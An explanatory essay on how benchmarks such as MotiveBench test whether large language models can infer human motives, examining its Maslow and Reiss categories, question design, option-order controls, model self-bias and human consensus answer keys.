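# Testing whether large language models reason about human motives, from basic needs to self-actualisation

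## Human motives and the lists used to classify them

Several research groups have built tests of whether large language models can work out why people do what they do. They took their categories of motives from psychology, mostly from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Steven Reiss's list of basic desires. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what those categories are and how well evidence supports them.

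A large language model, such as GPT-4o, Llama or Qwen, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, so anyone can give many models the same test and compare them. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model receives a situation, a question and a list of options, and replies with a letter, which a script compares with the key. This makes scoring easy and avoids disputes over the wording of free answers. But a score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. If the wrong options are obviously implausible, a model can do well without understanding much, and even guessing at random among six options gets one question in six right on average.

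One item in *MotiveBench* (2025), by Yong, Lian and colleagues, is about an astrophysicist who has to give the keynote at a demanding conference on dark matter. She spends long evenings on her talk, gives up rest and seems unusually tense. The question is why she prepares so carefully. The correct answer is that she worries about falling short of the audience's standards. The other five options are that she wants to impress people, win research funding, meet other scientists or advance knowledge, or that she enjoys the thrill of public speaking. All six are ordinary reasons for working late, and only a few details, such as her tension, favour the correct one.

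MotiveBench consists of short written scenarios like this one. In MultivationBench (2026), by Chung, Chan and colleagues, models follow a character's motives through an illustrated story. In PapersPlease (2025), models decide whose needs to meet.

### What a motive is

Psychologists usually describe motivation as an inner force that leads people to start, continue or stop doing something. Nobody can observe it directly. Yong and colleagues define it as the driving force behind a person's actions, based on needs, goals or emotional state. A motive, then, is the need, goal or feeling that explains why a person does something.

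An accountant who stays at the office until nine to finish a budget could have any of several motives. She may need the overtime pay for food, or she may have heard rumours of layoffs. Perhaps she doesn't want to leave a colleague alone with the same budget, or she wants the manager to notice her, or she is good at this work and likes finding out how good. What she means to do, her intention, is the same in every case, but her motive, which is what makes finishing the budget tonight worthwhile to her, differs.

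Emotions are harder to separate from motives. Anxiety may keep the accountant at her desk. She may also feel relieved once the budget is done, but that feeling results from the act and doesn't explain it. In *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers describe the mental states of characters in 15,000 very short stories. They distinguished motives from emotional reactions by time, with motives coming before an event and reactions after it. That works well enough as an instruction to annotators, but it has no separate category for a feeling that is itself the reason for acting.

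A personality trait is a lasting tendency. Calling the accountant conscientious may explain why she stays late more often than the man at the next desk, but not what she wants from staying late this evening. Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, criticised naive trait psychology for tracing an aggressive act to aggressiveness and stopping there. Reiss links traits more closely to motives. In his theory, people differ in how strongly they feel each basic desire, and many ordinary traits are habits they form to suit their unusually strong or weak desires.

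Some behaviour has no motive. Maslow's examples include speaking in a bass voice and the springy walk of a healthy man. For each line of a story, Rashkin and colleagues therefore first asked four people whether the character was acting on purpose. They asked about the motive only if at least two said yes, which excluded lines such as "Alex trips".

Maslow thought that an act usually serves several or all of the basic needs at once. This fits badly with multiple-choice tests such as MotiveBench, where each question has one correct option. Chung and colleagues allow a behaviour to have more than one label, yet about 93% of the 4,023 behaviours in their benchmark ended up with a single Maslow level. Their stories may be simpler than real life, or the annotators may have chosen only the most obvious motive. It seems safest to treat a single label as the main motive, not the only one.

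### Maslow's needs, from five levels to eight

Maslow's 1943 scheme has five sets of basic needs. He argued that they have an order of urgency, which he called prepotency. A starving man dreams and thinks only of food and forgets about poetry or new shoes, and once he eats regularly other needs take over. Yong and colleagues give a sample scenario for each level, which shows what the levels cover in practice:

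- Physiological needs are those of the body, such as food, water, warmth and sleep. Yara, a student with two part-time jobs, looks for an affordable brunch, orders a large breakfast platter and devours it.
- Safety needs concern protection from harm and a predictable life. Maslow mentions savings accounts, insurance and secure jobs. Owen, an IT specialist, buys fireproof storage and surge protection for his home office.
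- Love and belonging needs concern friends, partners, family and a place in a group. Harry, lonely in a new city, gets talking to a bartender and invites the bartender along to a wedding.
- Esteem needs come in two kinds. People want strength, achievement and independence, and they also want recognition from others. Suresh, who writes a football blog, spends hours criticising a referee's decision in spite of threats from rival fans.
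- Self-actualisation is the wish to become everything one is capable of becoming. "A musician must make music," as Maslow put it. Samantha, a graduate student in psychology, keeps thinking about a debate on free will and what it might mean for her research.

The lower levels are easier to recognise than the higher ones. Yara's reason for eating is clear. Suresh may be protecting his standing as a commentator, but he could just as well be defending his team or be angry at an injustice. Samantha may simply be curious, a motive that fits most naturally under self-actualisation in Maslow's original five levels.

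Chung and colleagues use a later version with eight levels, where she would fit the cognitive level at least as well. It adds cognitive needs (knowledge, understanding, exploration), aesthetic needs (beauty, balance, form) and transcendence (values beyond the self, such as altruism or spiritual connection). The cognitive level has its roots in the 1943 paper, where Maslow first treated learning partly as a way to feel safe and partly, in intelligent people, as a form of self-actualisation. But because people often pursue knowledge at great risk to their safety, he "rather tentatively" proposed a basic desire to know, with a desire to understand built on top of it. The same behaviour can therefore fall under a different level when the number of levels changes, so a model's self-actualisation scores on a five-level and an eight-level benchmark do not refer to quite the same motives.

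### Reiss's desires and Alderfer's three classes

Even eight levels are coarse. If the accountant stays late for esteem, she may want to gain a higher rank, have more say over what her colleagues do, beat a rival or keep to her code of duty. Reiss's list of 16 basic desires separates these motives into status, power, vengeance (which includes the wish to compete and win) and honour.

Rashkin and colleagues combined the two lists. They worried that a long set of abstract terms would overwhelm their annotators, so they made the Reiss labels sub-categories of Maslow's levels. They counted 19 Reiss motives, where the later benchmarks count 16. Yong and colleagues took over the arrangement for MotiveBench. Chung and colleagues group the desires as follows:

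| Need level | Reiss desires in this group |
|---|---|
| Physiological | Eating; physical exercise |
| Safety | Order (organising, ritual); saving (collecting, frugality); tranquility (avoiding anxiety and fear) |
| Love and belonging | Acceptance (approval); family (raising one's own children); romance (sex and courting); social contact (company of peers) |
| Esteem | Status (social standing); power (influence, leadership); vengeance (getting even, competing, winning); honour (obeying a traditional moral code) |
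| Cognitive | Curiosity (knowledge) |
| Aesthetic | None |
| Self-actualisation | Independence (autonomy) |
| Transcendence | Idealism (improving society, altruism, justice) |

Some of these placements look forced. A character who rearranges the flowers because they look better that way fits one of Maslow's levels, but the closest Reiss desire is order, which is a poor match. Honour is placed under esteem, although people also keep to a moral code when nobody is watching. The wish to raise children is placed under love and belonging, but Maslow gives the desire to be an ideal mother as one form self-actualisation can take.

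When two of Rashkin and colleagues' annotators chose different Reiss motives for the same act, the motives mostly belonged to the same Maslow level. This is only weak evidence for grouping the motives by level, because the annotators chose Reiss labels as sub-categories of the levels. Other disagreements were between motives with similar themes, such as serenity (mental relaxation) and rest (physical relaxation). Overall agreement was modest. Pairs of annotators agreed on 77% of the yes-or-no decisions about Maslow levels, but much of that could be luck. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.3. Rashkin and colleagues caution that the uneven frequency of the categories lowers alpha, so agreement is probably somewhat better than 0.3 suggests.

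In 1969 Clayton Alderfer reduced Maslow's levels to three classes: existence (the material requirements of life), relatedness (relationships that matter to a person) and growth (personal development). Growth includes self-actualisation and the inner part of esteem, such as self-respect, while recognition from other people belongs to relatedness. PapersPlease builds on these three classes.

### Where independence belongs

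A wish for independence is hard to classify as either esteem or self-actualisation. The definitions that Chung and colleagues show to models put independence under esteem, along with dignity, achievement and mastery, but their grouping of Reiss's desires puts it under self-actualisation, as the only desire there.

The conflict appears in a sample item about a woman with a pink mohawk who is excited about a road trip with her partner. The model has to pick the reason for her excitement. Among the eight Maslow options, the esteem option is that she wants to affirm her independence and feel a sense of accomplishment, while the self-actualisation option mentions personal growth and self-discovery. Among the sixteen Reiss options, the independence option is that she wants to assert her autonomy by choosing a spontaneous route. A model that picked the esteem option and the independence option would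 have answered consistently. But anyone who used the grouping to convert the Reiss answer into a Maslow level would get self-actualisation and wrongly conclude that the model had contradicted itself.

Grouping the Reiss motives under Maslow's levels has little effect on the published scores, because Chung and colleagues collect Maslow and Reiss labels separately, score each set against its own key, and use the grouping only to aid discussion. It would distort any analysis that added up Reiss results by level, especially for self-actualisation, where independence is the only Reiss motive counted.

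Maslow's own text favours placing independence under esteem, since he lists independence and freedom there next to strength and achievement, and Yong and colleagues follow him. It could also belong under self-actualisation, because a person may want to run her own life so that she can develop as she wishes, whether or not it raises her opinion of herself. People probably want independence for both reasons, so a scenario needs enough detail to show which one applies. Alderfer's growth category covers both, which avoids the problem but loses the distinction.

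The same problem arises with motives other than independence. Chung and colleagues list sex as a physiological need but put romance, which they define as the desire for sex, under love and belonging. Maslow had warned that love and sex are different and that sexual behaviour usually serves more than one need. Chung and colleagues also include acceptance by others in their definitions of both belonging and esteem. When a model's answer differs from the answer key where two categories overlap, the fault may lie in how the categories are defined.

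### Whether needs come in a fixed order

The best-known criticism of Maslow concerns the order of the levels. Textbooks usually draw them as a pyramid, though Illinois State University's summary of the theory notes that the original paper does not contain one. Maslow himself called the order "not nearly as rigid" as his account may have implied, and he listed exceptions. Some people put self-esteem before love, some create in spite of hunger, and martyrs give up everything for an ideal. A man may quit his job to keep his self-respect and then, after six months of near-starvation, ask for the job back. Maslow also did not think that one need has to be fully satisfied before the next appears. Using figures he admitted were arbitrary, he imagined an average citizen who is 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in self-esteem and 10% in self-actualisation.

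Maslow also limited his claim to what people want. Someone who lacks two things will want the more basic one more, but many other influences determine what that person does. So even if the hierarchy is correct, the order of its levels is not enough to predict what a character will do next.

Later research went further than these concessions. In 1976 Wahba and Bridwell reviewed studies of the theory, many of them in workplaces, and noted that a number of them had failed to reproduce Maslow's five categories. In 2011 Tay and Diener used survey data from 123 countries to compare how far people's needs were satisfied with how well they felt. The benefit of satisfying a given need depended little on whether the person's other needs were satisfied, which would be surprising if higher needs mattered only after lower ones were met.

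Some evidence does support Maslow's hierarchy. *Maslow and the motivation hierarchy* developed questionnaires for all five needs and found that satisfaction of each higher need was statistically predicted by satisfaction of the one directly below it, as the theory implies. But all five measures also rose with life satisfaction and family support and fell with anxiety, so people whose lives are going well may just report that most of their needs are satisfied. The correlations also cannot show which need was satisfied first.

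Chung and colleagues reply that their benchmark does not depend on a strict order. They treat the levels as broad, readable labels. This is not entirely consistent with their description elsewhere of the hierarchy as a theory of which needs take priority, but the scoring supports their reply. If the answer key lists love and belonging, a model that answers safety loses exactly as much as one that answers transcendence. MotiveBench also uses the levels to spread its scenarios over different kinds of need and to break down the results, and a model can answer every question without ranking the needs.

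This seems a good reply to Tay and Diener, but a weaker one to Wahba and Bridwell, who objected partly to the categories themselves. If people's needs don't divide into these five groups, dropping the order doesn't help, and a difference between a model's scores on two neighbouring levels becomes harder to interpret. The labels can still be useful for sorting and finding examples, provided that annotators apply them consistently.

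### Self-determination theory

The main alternative to Maslow's theory is Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory. Its three psychological needs are autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence and relatedness. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, report that studies of these needs have increased exponentially since about 2000. These researchers are proponents of the theory, but the growth suggests that a psychologist designing a test of motives today might well not start from Maslow.

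Chung and colleagues considered the theory but left it for future work. They wanted a larger and less abstract set of labels than its three needs to cover a wide range of everyday behaviour, and they regard the theory as most useful for studying intrinsic motivation, meaning the motivation to do something for its own sake. Their concern has some merit, because the three psychological needs offer no obvious place for a character who eats because she is hungry or locks the door because she is frightened, and both motives are common in stories. The objection that the needs are too abstract is less convincing, because the researchers' own list includes self-actualisation and transcendence, which are also abstract.

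Self-determination theory also avoids the problem of how to classify independence, because autonomy is one of its three needs. The problem returns when someone translates between the theories. Illinois State University matches relatedness to Maslow's love needs and puts both autonomy and competence under esteem. This places autonomy in a different category from the one where Chung and colleagues' grouping puts independence.

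## How a scenario test of motives is built

Besides a list of motives, a test needs characters and enough information about each to favour one motive over the others. If the scenario didn't mention the astrophysicist's tension and her demanding audience, for example, a reader couldn't tell whether she prepared so carefully out of worry or ambition. Earlier tests gave much less of this information, and MotiveBench was designed to give more.

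### Short stories and one-line situations

Rashkin and colleagues used existing stories of a few sentences each. For every line in which a character acted on purpose, three crowdworkers read the line and everything before it, wrote what caused the behaviour, and chose the closest categories from Maslow's and Reiss's lists. For a story about a messy cousin, one worker wrote that the narrator wanted "to have company" and chose love and family. Category labels cost about $4 a story, compared with $1 for written explanations alone, so the researchers bought them for a third of the stories.

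They then trained small neural networks to predict the labels, with and without the earlier lines about the same character. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. On Maslow's levels, random guessing scored about 13. One network scored 29.0 from the current line alone and 32.5 with the earlier lines. A simpler method based on word counts improved more, from 24.9 to 32.0. The earlier lines helped, but not very much, and no method scored above 35.2.

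Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, used multiple choice and a much larger set of 37,588 questions. They started from a database of short event phrases, such as one person spilling something all over the floor. Crowdworkers added names and a little detail, then wrote a question and its correct answers. In one item, Tracy presses awkwardly against Austin in a small lift, and the question is why. The correct answer is to squeeze into the lift, and the wrong answers are to get close to Austin and to flirt. Only about 12% of the questions concern motives. The others are about feelings, character, consequences, and what a person needed to do before or will want to do afterwards.

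Wrong answers are hard to write because people's attempts often sound wrong. Sap and colleagues therefore collected some of their wrong answers using a method they call question-switching. They showed workers the same situation with a different question, and used the correct answers to that question as wrong answers to the original one. For example, if Alex has just spilled food, "get ready to eat" is a sensible answer to what Alex did beforehand but a poor answer to what Alex will want to do next.

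The method only partly worked. BERT-large, a small language model by later standards, answered 64.5% of the test questions correctly after training on the rest of the data, while people got about 84%. When the researchers trained it on the answer options without the situation or the question, it still got 45.5% right on their development questions, where guessing would give 33.3%. The options must have contained some clue to the correct answer, even though the designers had worked hard to prevent this.

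### Three complaints about the earlier tests

Yong and colleagues think the situations in SocialIQA and similar benchmarks are too thin, with no detailed setting or account of who the character is. They also think that the answer is often visible in the text, so a model can find it by matching words, and that the questions have little basis in theories of motivation.

Their example of the first two faults is a SocialIQA item about Kendall, who takes the kids to a museum because he wants to learn about history and teach them new things. The question is how to describe Kendall's intentions, and the correct answer is that he wanted to teach the kids new things. The other two options, "calm" and "satisfied", are not intentions. They look like answers to a question about how Kendall felt, so they may well come from question-switching.

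This item is clearly poor, but it doesn't represent all of SocialIQA. The item about Tracy requires a reader to infer that the lift was full. Sap and colleagues themselves provide better support for the complaint. They suspected from BERT-large's errors that such models may learn only which words go together. For instance, the model chose arriving at a hotel as something a guest would want to do after checking in.

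Yong and colleagues make the same complaint about theory against both SocialIQA and the work of Rashkin and colleagues. The complaint is fair to SocialIQA, which took its question types from a database of causes and effects, but not to Rashkin and colleagues, since MotiveBench took its arrangement of Maslow's and Reiss's lists from them.

Contexts in MotiveBench are much longer than those in SocialIQA. Yong and colleagues report an average of 96 tokens (words or parts of words) per context in MotiveBench and 20 in SocialIQA, with about 14 of the 20 for the situation and 6 for the question. The MotiveBench figure doesn't match the averages they give for its three sources, which are 97, 87 and 225 tokens. These average about 127 when weighted by the number of scenarios from each source. On either figure, MotiveBench contexts contain at least four times as much text, but some of it is there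 to distract, so a model doesn't receive four times as much useful evidence.

### From a character to a finished question

Yong and colleagues break every case into four parts: scenario, profile, motivation and behaviour. Here "scenario" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere, and covers only the circumstances and what sets events going. The profile is who the person is, the behaviour is what the person does, and the motivation is the reason. Leaving out different parts produces three types of question:

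- A motive question gives the circumstances, the profile and the behaviour, and the model has to choose the motive.
- A behaviour question gives the circumstances, the profile and the motive, and the model has to choose the likeliest behaviour.
- A joint question gives only the circumstances and the profile, and each option pairs a behaviour with a motive.

Yong and colleagues consider the joint question the hardest and the closest to what an autonomous agent would have to do, since nobody tells an agent playing a person what that person wants.

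The 200 scenarios came from three sources. Half were based on Persona-Hub, a collection of short character descriptions made for generating synthetic data. A typical description is a single line about an astrophysicist who studies dark matter and comments on a colleague's research. A language model invented the circumstances, behaviour and motive for each character. Another 50 scenarios came from Amazon reviews in 33 product categories, and the last 50 from blog posts. For the reviews and posts, models such as Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B first selected texts that showed one of Maslow's needs. They were told to prefer a review from a customer who bought a phone to keep in touch with family over one from a customer who liked how the phone looked.

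Yong and colleagues describe the reviews and blogs as real-life scenarios, but here too models added a lot of detail. One customer had bought a bracket for a monitor without screw holes, wanted to set up two screens, and spent about half an hour on the job. From this review, a model extracted a scenario about an IT specialist working from home, whose motive was a stable and secure setup. The customer mentions neither IT work nor a home office, and gives the second screen as the reason. The extracted motive fits Maslow's safety level much better than the customer's stated motive does.

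Next, a model acting as question writer expanded each case into three questions with six options each. Its instructions required one correct answer and five wrong ones, each connected to something in the text. Every question also had to include irrelevant details and avoid stating the answer outright. Three other models reviewed the questions, one checking whether they made sense, one whether the answers were correct, and one whether they were difficult enough. Their comments went back for revision, with instructions to keep the distracting details. This continued until the reviewers had no more suggestions or five rounds had passed.

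Strong models then answered the questions, and Yong and colleagues used the results to sort the questions into easy, medium and difficult, keeping a balanced mix. This is a sensible way to avoid a test that every model passes or fails, but it makes the general level of the scores partly a design choice. Every model would have scored lower with a larger share of difficult questions. The gap between a model's score and 100% therefore isn't a natural measure of how far models are from people, although comparisons between models are less affected.

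The researchers then reviewed all 600 questions themselves, spending about six minutes on each, or some 60 hours in total. They corrected logical and factual errors, and found some questions on which people would not clearly agree on an answer. Outside annotators later checked the answers.

### Dr Emily Carter's three questions

The keynote speaker from the astrophysics item is called Dr Emily Carter, and she appears in one question of each type.

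| Question type | What the text gives | What the model has to choose | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | A keynote at a demanding conference, long evenings of preparation, unusual tension | Why she prepares so carefully | She worries that her talk may fall short |
| Behaviour | An offer of a visiting professorship abroad, a disabled brother who needs her support, a wish to balance career and family | How she responds to the offer | She proposes an arrangement that allows for both |
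| Joint | Her return from a year's sabbatical, urgent work, a brother who has become chronically ill | What she does next, and why | She delegates tasks to her team so that she can reconcile work and family |

Each wrong option in the motive question is based on a detail in the text. The experts in the audience make it plausible that she wants to impress people or meet other scientists. Her research suggests that she wants to get funding or advance knowledge, and the evenings she gives up could mean that she enjoys the challenge. The text never states that she is worried about the quality of her talk, but it comes close by stating that she is anxious about the event. A model could therefore find the answer by looking for the option with a matching emotion, which is similar to the word matching that Yong and colleagues criticise in SocialIQA.

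Small changes to a wrong option can also make the question harder. Yong and colleagues print the first option in two wordings. Dr Carter wants to impress her colleagues and friends in one, and to impress her colleagues and gain recognition in the field in the other. The second is harder to rule out, because someone hoping for recognition from the leading experts has good reason to be tense.

The behaviour question gives the motive, which is to balance career and family. This rules out accepting the post at once or turning it down, because each gives up one side. Accepting the post and taking frequent long breaks to look after her brother is harder to rule out, because it would serve both aims. It is worse mainly because a university is unlikely to tolerate it, which takes some practical sense to recognise. But a model can pick the correct option without that practical sense, because the option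 mentions both professional duties and family obligations and so almost repeats the motive in the question.

The text of the joint question lists the demands on her, which are a backlog of emails, a grant deadline, an experiment that needs her oversight, and her brother. It gives neither her motive nor her next act. Like the correct answer, one wrong option has her delegating work, but in order to settle back into her job, so a model has to check the motive as well as the behaviour. In another wrong option, she works excessive hours and does everything herself out of a sense of obligation. From this text alone, it is hard to see why that is less likely than delegating. Many researchers would do it, and so, it seems, would the Dr Carter of the keynote question, who sacrifices her rest to prepare a talk. The correct answer describes the sensible thing to do, but the text contains little evidence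 that she is sensible in this way.

The behaviour question and the joint question also both have a compromise as the correct answer and extreme wording in several wrong options. In these options, Dr Carter accepts the offer "without hesitation", rejects it "outright", or concentrates "exclusively" on her career. A model that tends to choose moderate options would get both questions right with little reasoning about Dr Carter. Three questions about one character can't show how common this pattern is in the other 597, but it would be easy to check.

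Each of the three questions has its own situation, although Yong and colleagues describe them as belonging to the same scenario and the instructions to the question writer call for one story and one profile. Even the facts about the brother differ, since he has a disability in one question and a recently diagnosed illness in another. A model receives only the text of the question it is answering. The all-three score counts a scenario only if a model answers all three questions correctly. For Dr Carter, at least, that score therefore measures whether a model makes three separate judgements correctly, not whether it has formed a consistent picture of one person.

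### Putting the options in six orders

Language models tend to favour some answer positions over others. If a model favours B, its score will be inflated on questions where B is correct. Yong and colleagues therefore put every question to every model six times, with the options in a different order each time, and averaged the results. The table shows the six orders, with the original options numbered 1 to 6. In the motive question about Dr Carter, the correct answer is option 2.

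| Options in the order shown | Letter of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | B |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | E |
| 3, 1, 6, 5, 4, 2 | F |
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 1, 4 | A |
| 5, 4, 1, 2, 6, 3 | D |
| 4, 6, 2, 1, 3, 5 | C |

Each option appears in each position once across the six orders, so a model that always replied with the same letter would be right in one order out of six, which is no better than chance. The design uses six of the 720 possible orders, so it can't balance everything. For example, option 5 comes directly before option 4 in three of the six, which could still affect a model's choice if comparing neighbouring options matters. This is probably a small problem. Yong and colleagues describe the wrong options as randomly shuffled each time, but the orders they list are fixed.

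Averaging a model's score over all six orders of the answer options prevents the model from gaining an advantage by favouring one letter, but it doesn't make the answers more consistent. A model that answers correctly in four of the six orders gets two thirds of the credit for that question. A stricter rule would give credit only for a correct answer in all six orders, and would show how much of a score depends on the order of the options.

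Changing the order of the options doesn't remove clues in their wording. In the questions from Persona-Hub, correct options are on average about one token longer than wrong ones (15.5 against 14.6); in those from Amazon reviews and blogs, there is almost no difference. Length alone is a weak clue, but it could add to others, such as the moderate tone of the correct answers about Dr Carter. Sap and colleagues looked for such clues by giving a model the options without the question. Yong and colleagues report no such test for MotiveBench, though one would be useful.

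Later work has gone further in removing clues that come from the answer format. *ABCD* (2026) introduces a set of questions made of random words, with the correct answer assigned at random. These questions test no knowledge, so any score above chance must come from a shortcut. *ABCD* proposes giving all options the same label, having the model write out its answer in full, and then finding the option closest in meaning. This adds about 3% to computing time. MotiveBench avoids one problem that *ABCD* describes, a bias from solved examples placed before the question, because its prompts contain none. But it relies on lettered options and, in its standard version, on one-letter replies.

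### Models as authors of the test

Language models generated or expanded most of the situations in MotiveBench, wrote the questions and options, and helped select the final set. Some of the same models then took the test. One might object that a model will do well on questions like those it would write.

There is good evidence that this can happen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, and gave every test to all seven. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of the group. They did the same for a test made by people, and defined a model's self-bias as the difference:

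self-bias = (model's score ÷ group average, on its own test) − (model's score ÷ group average, on the human-made test)

The average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-made mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above average on its own test.

Yuan and colleagues also estimated where the bias came from. Most of it, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, came from errors in the answer key. A model that marks a wrong answer as correct tends to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test. The choice of topics contributed 18% and 11%, and writing style contributed 15% and 9%.

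Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a stronger effect in machine translation, where each model ranked itself first. The models both wrote the test material and graded the translations, and the two sources of bias reinforced each other. MotiveBench is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't need a model to grade the answers.

Other researchers looked for self-bias and didn't find it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports a test in which models have to spot the part of a text that doesn't belong. Models from four families wrote versions of the test, and no family had an advantage or came first on its own version. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) is closer in subject to MotiveBench because it is about people with conflicting social roles. When a different model wrote the scenarios, the ranking of the tested models stayed much the same.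 Self-bias therefore seems to depend on the task and on how carefully the designers control for it.

In response to the objection, Yong and colleagues say that they used several models at different stages and that people revised every question at the end. The human revision is the stronger defence, because if errors in the answer key cause most of the bias, then correcting the key by hand, as they did for all 600 questions, removes most of it. Using several models helps less. Yuan and colleagues point out that when designers simply pool questions from different models, each question keeps the bias of the model that wrote it. To deal with this, they had the models rephrase one another's questions.

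The results give no sign of strong favouritism either. Yong and colleagues name Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as question writers, and both scored below GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4o may have been the better model, and GPT models also helped to sort the questions by difficulty. Grok and Gemini likewise helped Chung and colleagues build MultivationBench and were also tested on it, and the researchers concede that their checks can't rule out an effect on the scores.

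A bias that all models share would be harder to detect. Yuan and colleagues' measure compares each model with the group, so it would miss anything that raises every score by the same amount. Models learn from similar text and may make similar assumptions about how people behave. If so, the situations in MotiveBench could be ones that fit those assumptions, such as a busy scientist with a sick brother sensibly delegating her work. Human revision removes answers that people reject, but it can't add situations that no model generated. A good test would be to have people write a few dozen scenarios from their own lives and see whether models score lower on those.

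### What the format leaves out

Yong and colleagues concede two limits. The first is that every question covers a single moment, in which a model chooses either the reason for one act or the next act. People carry out long series of actions, usually without anyone asking them what they will do. In the joint question, Dr Carter delegates her tasks, but a week later her team might have missed the grant deadline, or her brother might need her every day. Her motive might then change, and a model's first answer is little evidence of whether its later answers would reflect the change. Yong and colleagues suggest placing models in a simulated world, where each plays a character over time and researchers study its actions.

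The second limit is that the benchmark is hard to renew. Its questions and answers are public, so they can end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well by reproducing memorised answers. Yong and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing new questions instead of using existing psychological tests, but that only protects against texts already in circulation. The risk grows as more researchers use the benchmark. At least two papers, *HumanLLM* (2026) and *Social-R1* (2026), have used it as an outside test for newly trained models. Replacing the questions regularly would help, but each new set of 600 would take another 60 hours to correct before any outside annotators saw it.

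Yong and colleagues propose training a model on their corrections so that it can revise new questions without human help. Updating the benchmark would then take much less work, but it would also remove the human revision that is their best answer to the objection about models writing their own test. A compromise might be to let the model revise all new questions and have people check a random sample, then review every question if the sample contains too many errors.

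## Human consensus as the correct answer

Dr Emily Carter is fictional, so Yong and colleagues couldn't ask her why she gave up her evenings to prepare a talk. They asked a group of people instead and counted the option the group preferred as correct. They concluded that even the best models fall short of human reasoning about motives. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the group's preference represents and how often a single person shares it.

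### Truth, consensus and the spread of answers

No answer key for these questions could be a list of true motives, meaning whatever actually moved each person to act. An invented character has no motive beyond what the text implies. The real reviewers and bloggers behind half of the scenarios did have motives, but the language models that rewrote their accounts could replace those motives, as happened with the monitor bracket.

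The consensus answer is the option that people as a group prefer, so it is a fact about readers rather than about the character. An answer key records this option but omits the spread of answers, which is the share of readers who choose each option. Suppose that 60% of readers put Dr Carter's late evenings down to worry and 40% to ambition. The consensus answer is worry, as it would be if the split were 95% to 5%. A model that answers "ambition" is marked wrong in both cases, although 40% of readers agree with it in the first and only 5% in the second.

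According to *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), a single correct label makes sense where people largely agree, for example on whether a picture contains a bird. Elsewhere people may disagree because a case is difficult or subjective, or because more than one answer is plausible. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates this kind of variation from annotation errors, where someone gives a label for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. It cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) predicts genuine disagreement wherever annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Guessing at a stranger's motives seems to be such a task.

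Asking more people doesn't necessarily settle which answer is correct. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators disagreed largely because of stable differences between them, such as how strictly they judged other people's labels. Adding annotators would give a more precise measure of these differences but wouldn't remove them.

### How the annotators chose

Between December 2024 and January 2025, 28 people signed up as annotators through a crowdsourcing platform. Yong and colleagues gave them a short trial and kept the 15 who did best, whose average age was 23.7. Each annotator spent about eight hours on 200 questions, one from every scenario, or about 2.4 minutes a question. Five people answered each of the 600 questions.

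Each annotator distributed six points over the six options in whole numbers. An annotator who was certain could give all six to one option, and one who was torn between two could give three to each. Annotators could also mark a question as unreasonable if the scenario contradicted itself or gave too little information, if no option made sense, or if three or more options seemed equally good. No question failed on these grounds, but a question with two equally good options would have passed, which is already a problem in a multiple-choice test.

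Yong and colleagues took the option with the highest points total as the consensus answer. This can differ from the result of a majority vote. For example, if three of five annotators each give three points to option A, two to B and one to C, and the other two give all six of their points to B, then B wins by 18 points to 9, even though most annotators prefer A.

At least three annotators agreed on 98.17% of the questions, and at least four on 82.5%. The consensus answer matched the researchers' prepared answer on 93% of the questions and differed on the other 42. Yong and colleagues then corrected inconsistent questions so that every final answer would follow the consensus.

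These figures are high for questions about motives, on which Rashkin and colleagues found only modest agreement. But their workers had to apply abstract categories to very short stories, while these annotators chose among six written-out explanations of a detailed situation. The trial may also have raised agreement, since if doing well in it meant giving the expected answers, it removed some of the people most likely to disagree.

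The 93% match between the annotators and the answer key was measured before the researchers corrected the key. The match afterwards was complete by design, so it is not further evidence that the key is right. Any answer the researchers changed to follow the five annotators depends on those annotators' judgment, so a new group would have to confirm it.

### The all-three score and its arithmetic

MotiveBench's main measure is the all-three score, the share of scenarios in which a model answers all three questions correctly. With six options per question, random guessing would score about 0.5% (1 in 216). GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models that Yong and colleagues tested, at 80.89%, followed by Qwen2.5-72B at 78.61%. All 29 models were released by the end of 2024.

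GPT-4o answered far fewer than one in five questions wrong, even though its all-three score was 81%. The table gives, in percentages, its per-question accuracy for each source of scenarios, the product of the three accuracies, and the all-three score that Yong and colleagues report.

| Source | Motive | Behaviour | Joint | Three multiplied | Reported all-three score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Hub | 93.81 | 91.31 | 90.06 | 77.1 | 76.94 |
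| Amazon reviews | 96.67 | 95.56 | 98.78 | 91.3 | 92.22 |
| Blogs | 93.89 | 88.78 | 92.56 | 77.2 | 77.44 |

With Persona-Hub counted double because it supplied twice as many scenarios, GPT-4o's average accuracy per question was about 93%. Cubing this gives

0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80

which is close to the headline score. Almost the whole distance between 93% and 81% comes from the requirement to get three answers right in a row. To reach an all-three score of 95%, a model would need to answer about 98.3% of single questions correctly.

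Multiplying works this well only if getting one question in a scenario right makes a correct answer to the others hardly more likely. If GPT-4o had understood some characters well and others badly, its correct answers would have clustered in the same scenarios, and its all-three score would have been clearly higher than the product. The score was not clearly higher, so it seems to measure three separate judgements across the whole benchmark, as it did for Dr Carter.

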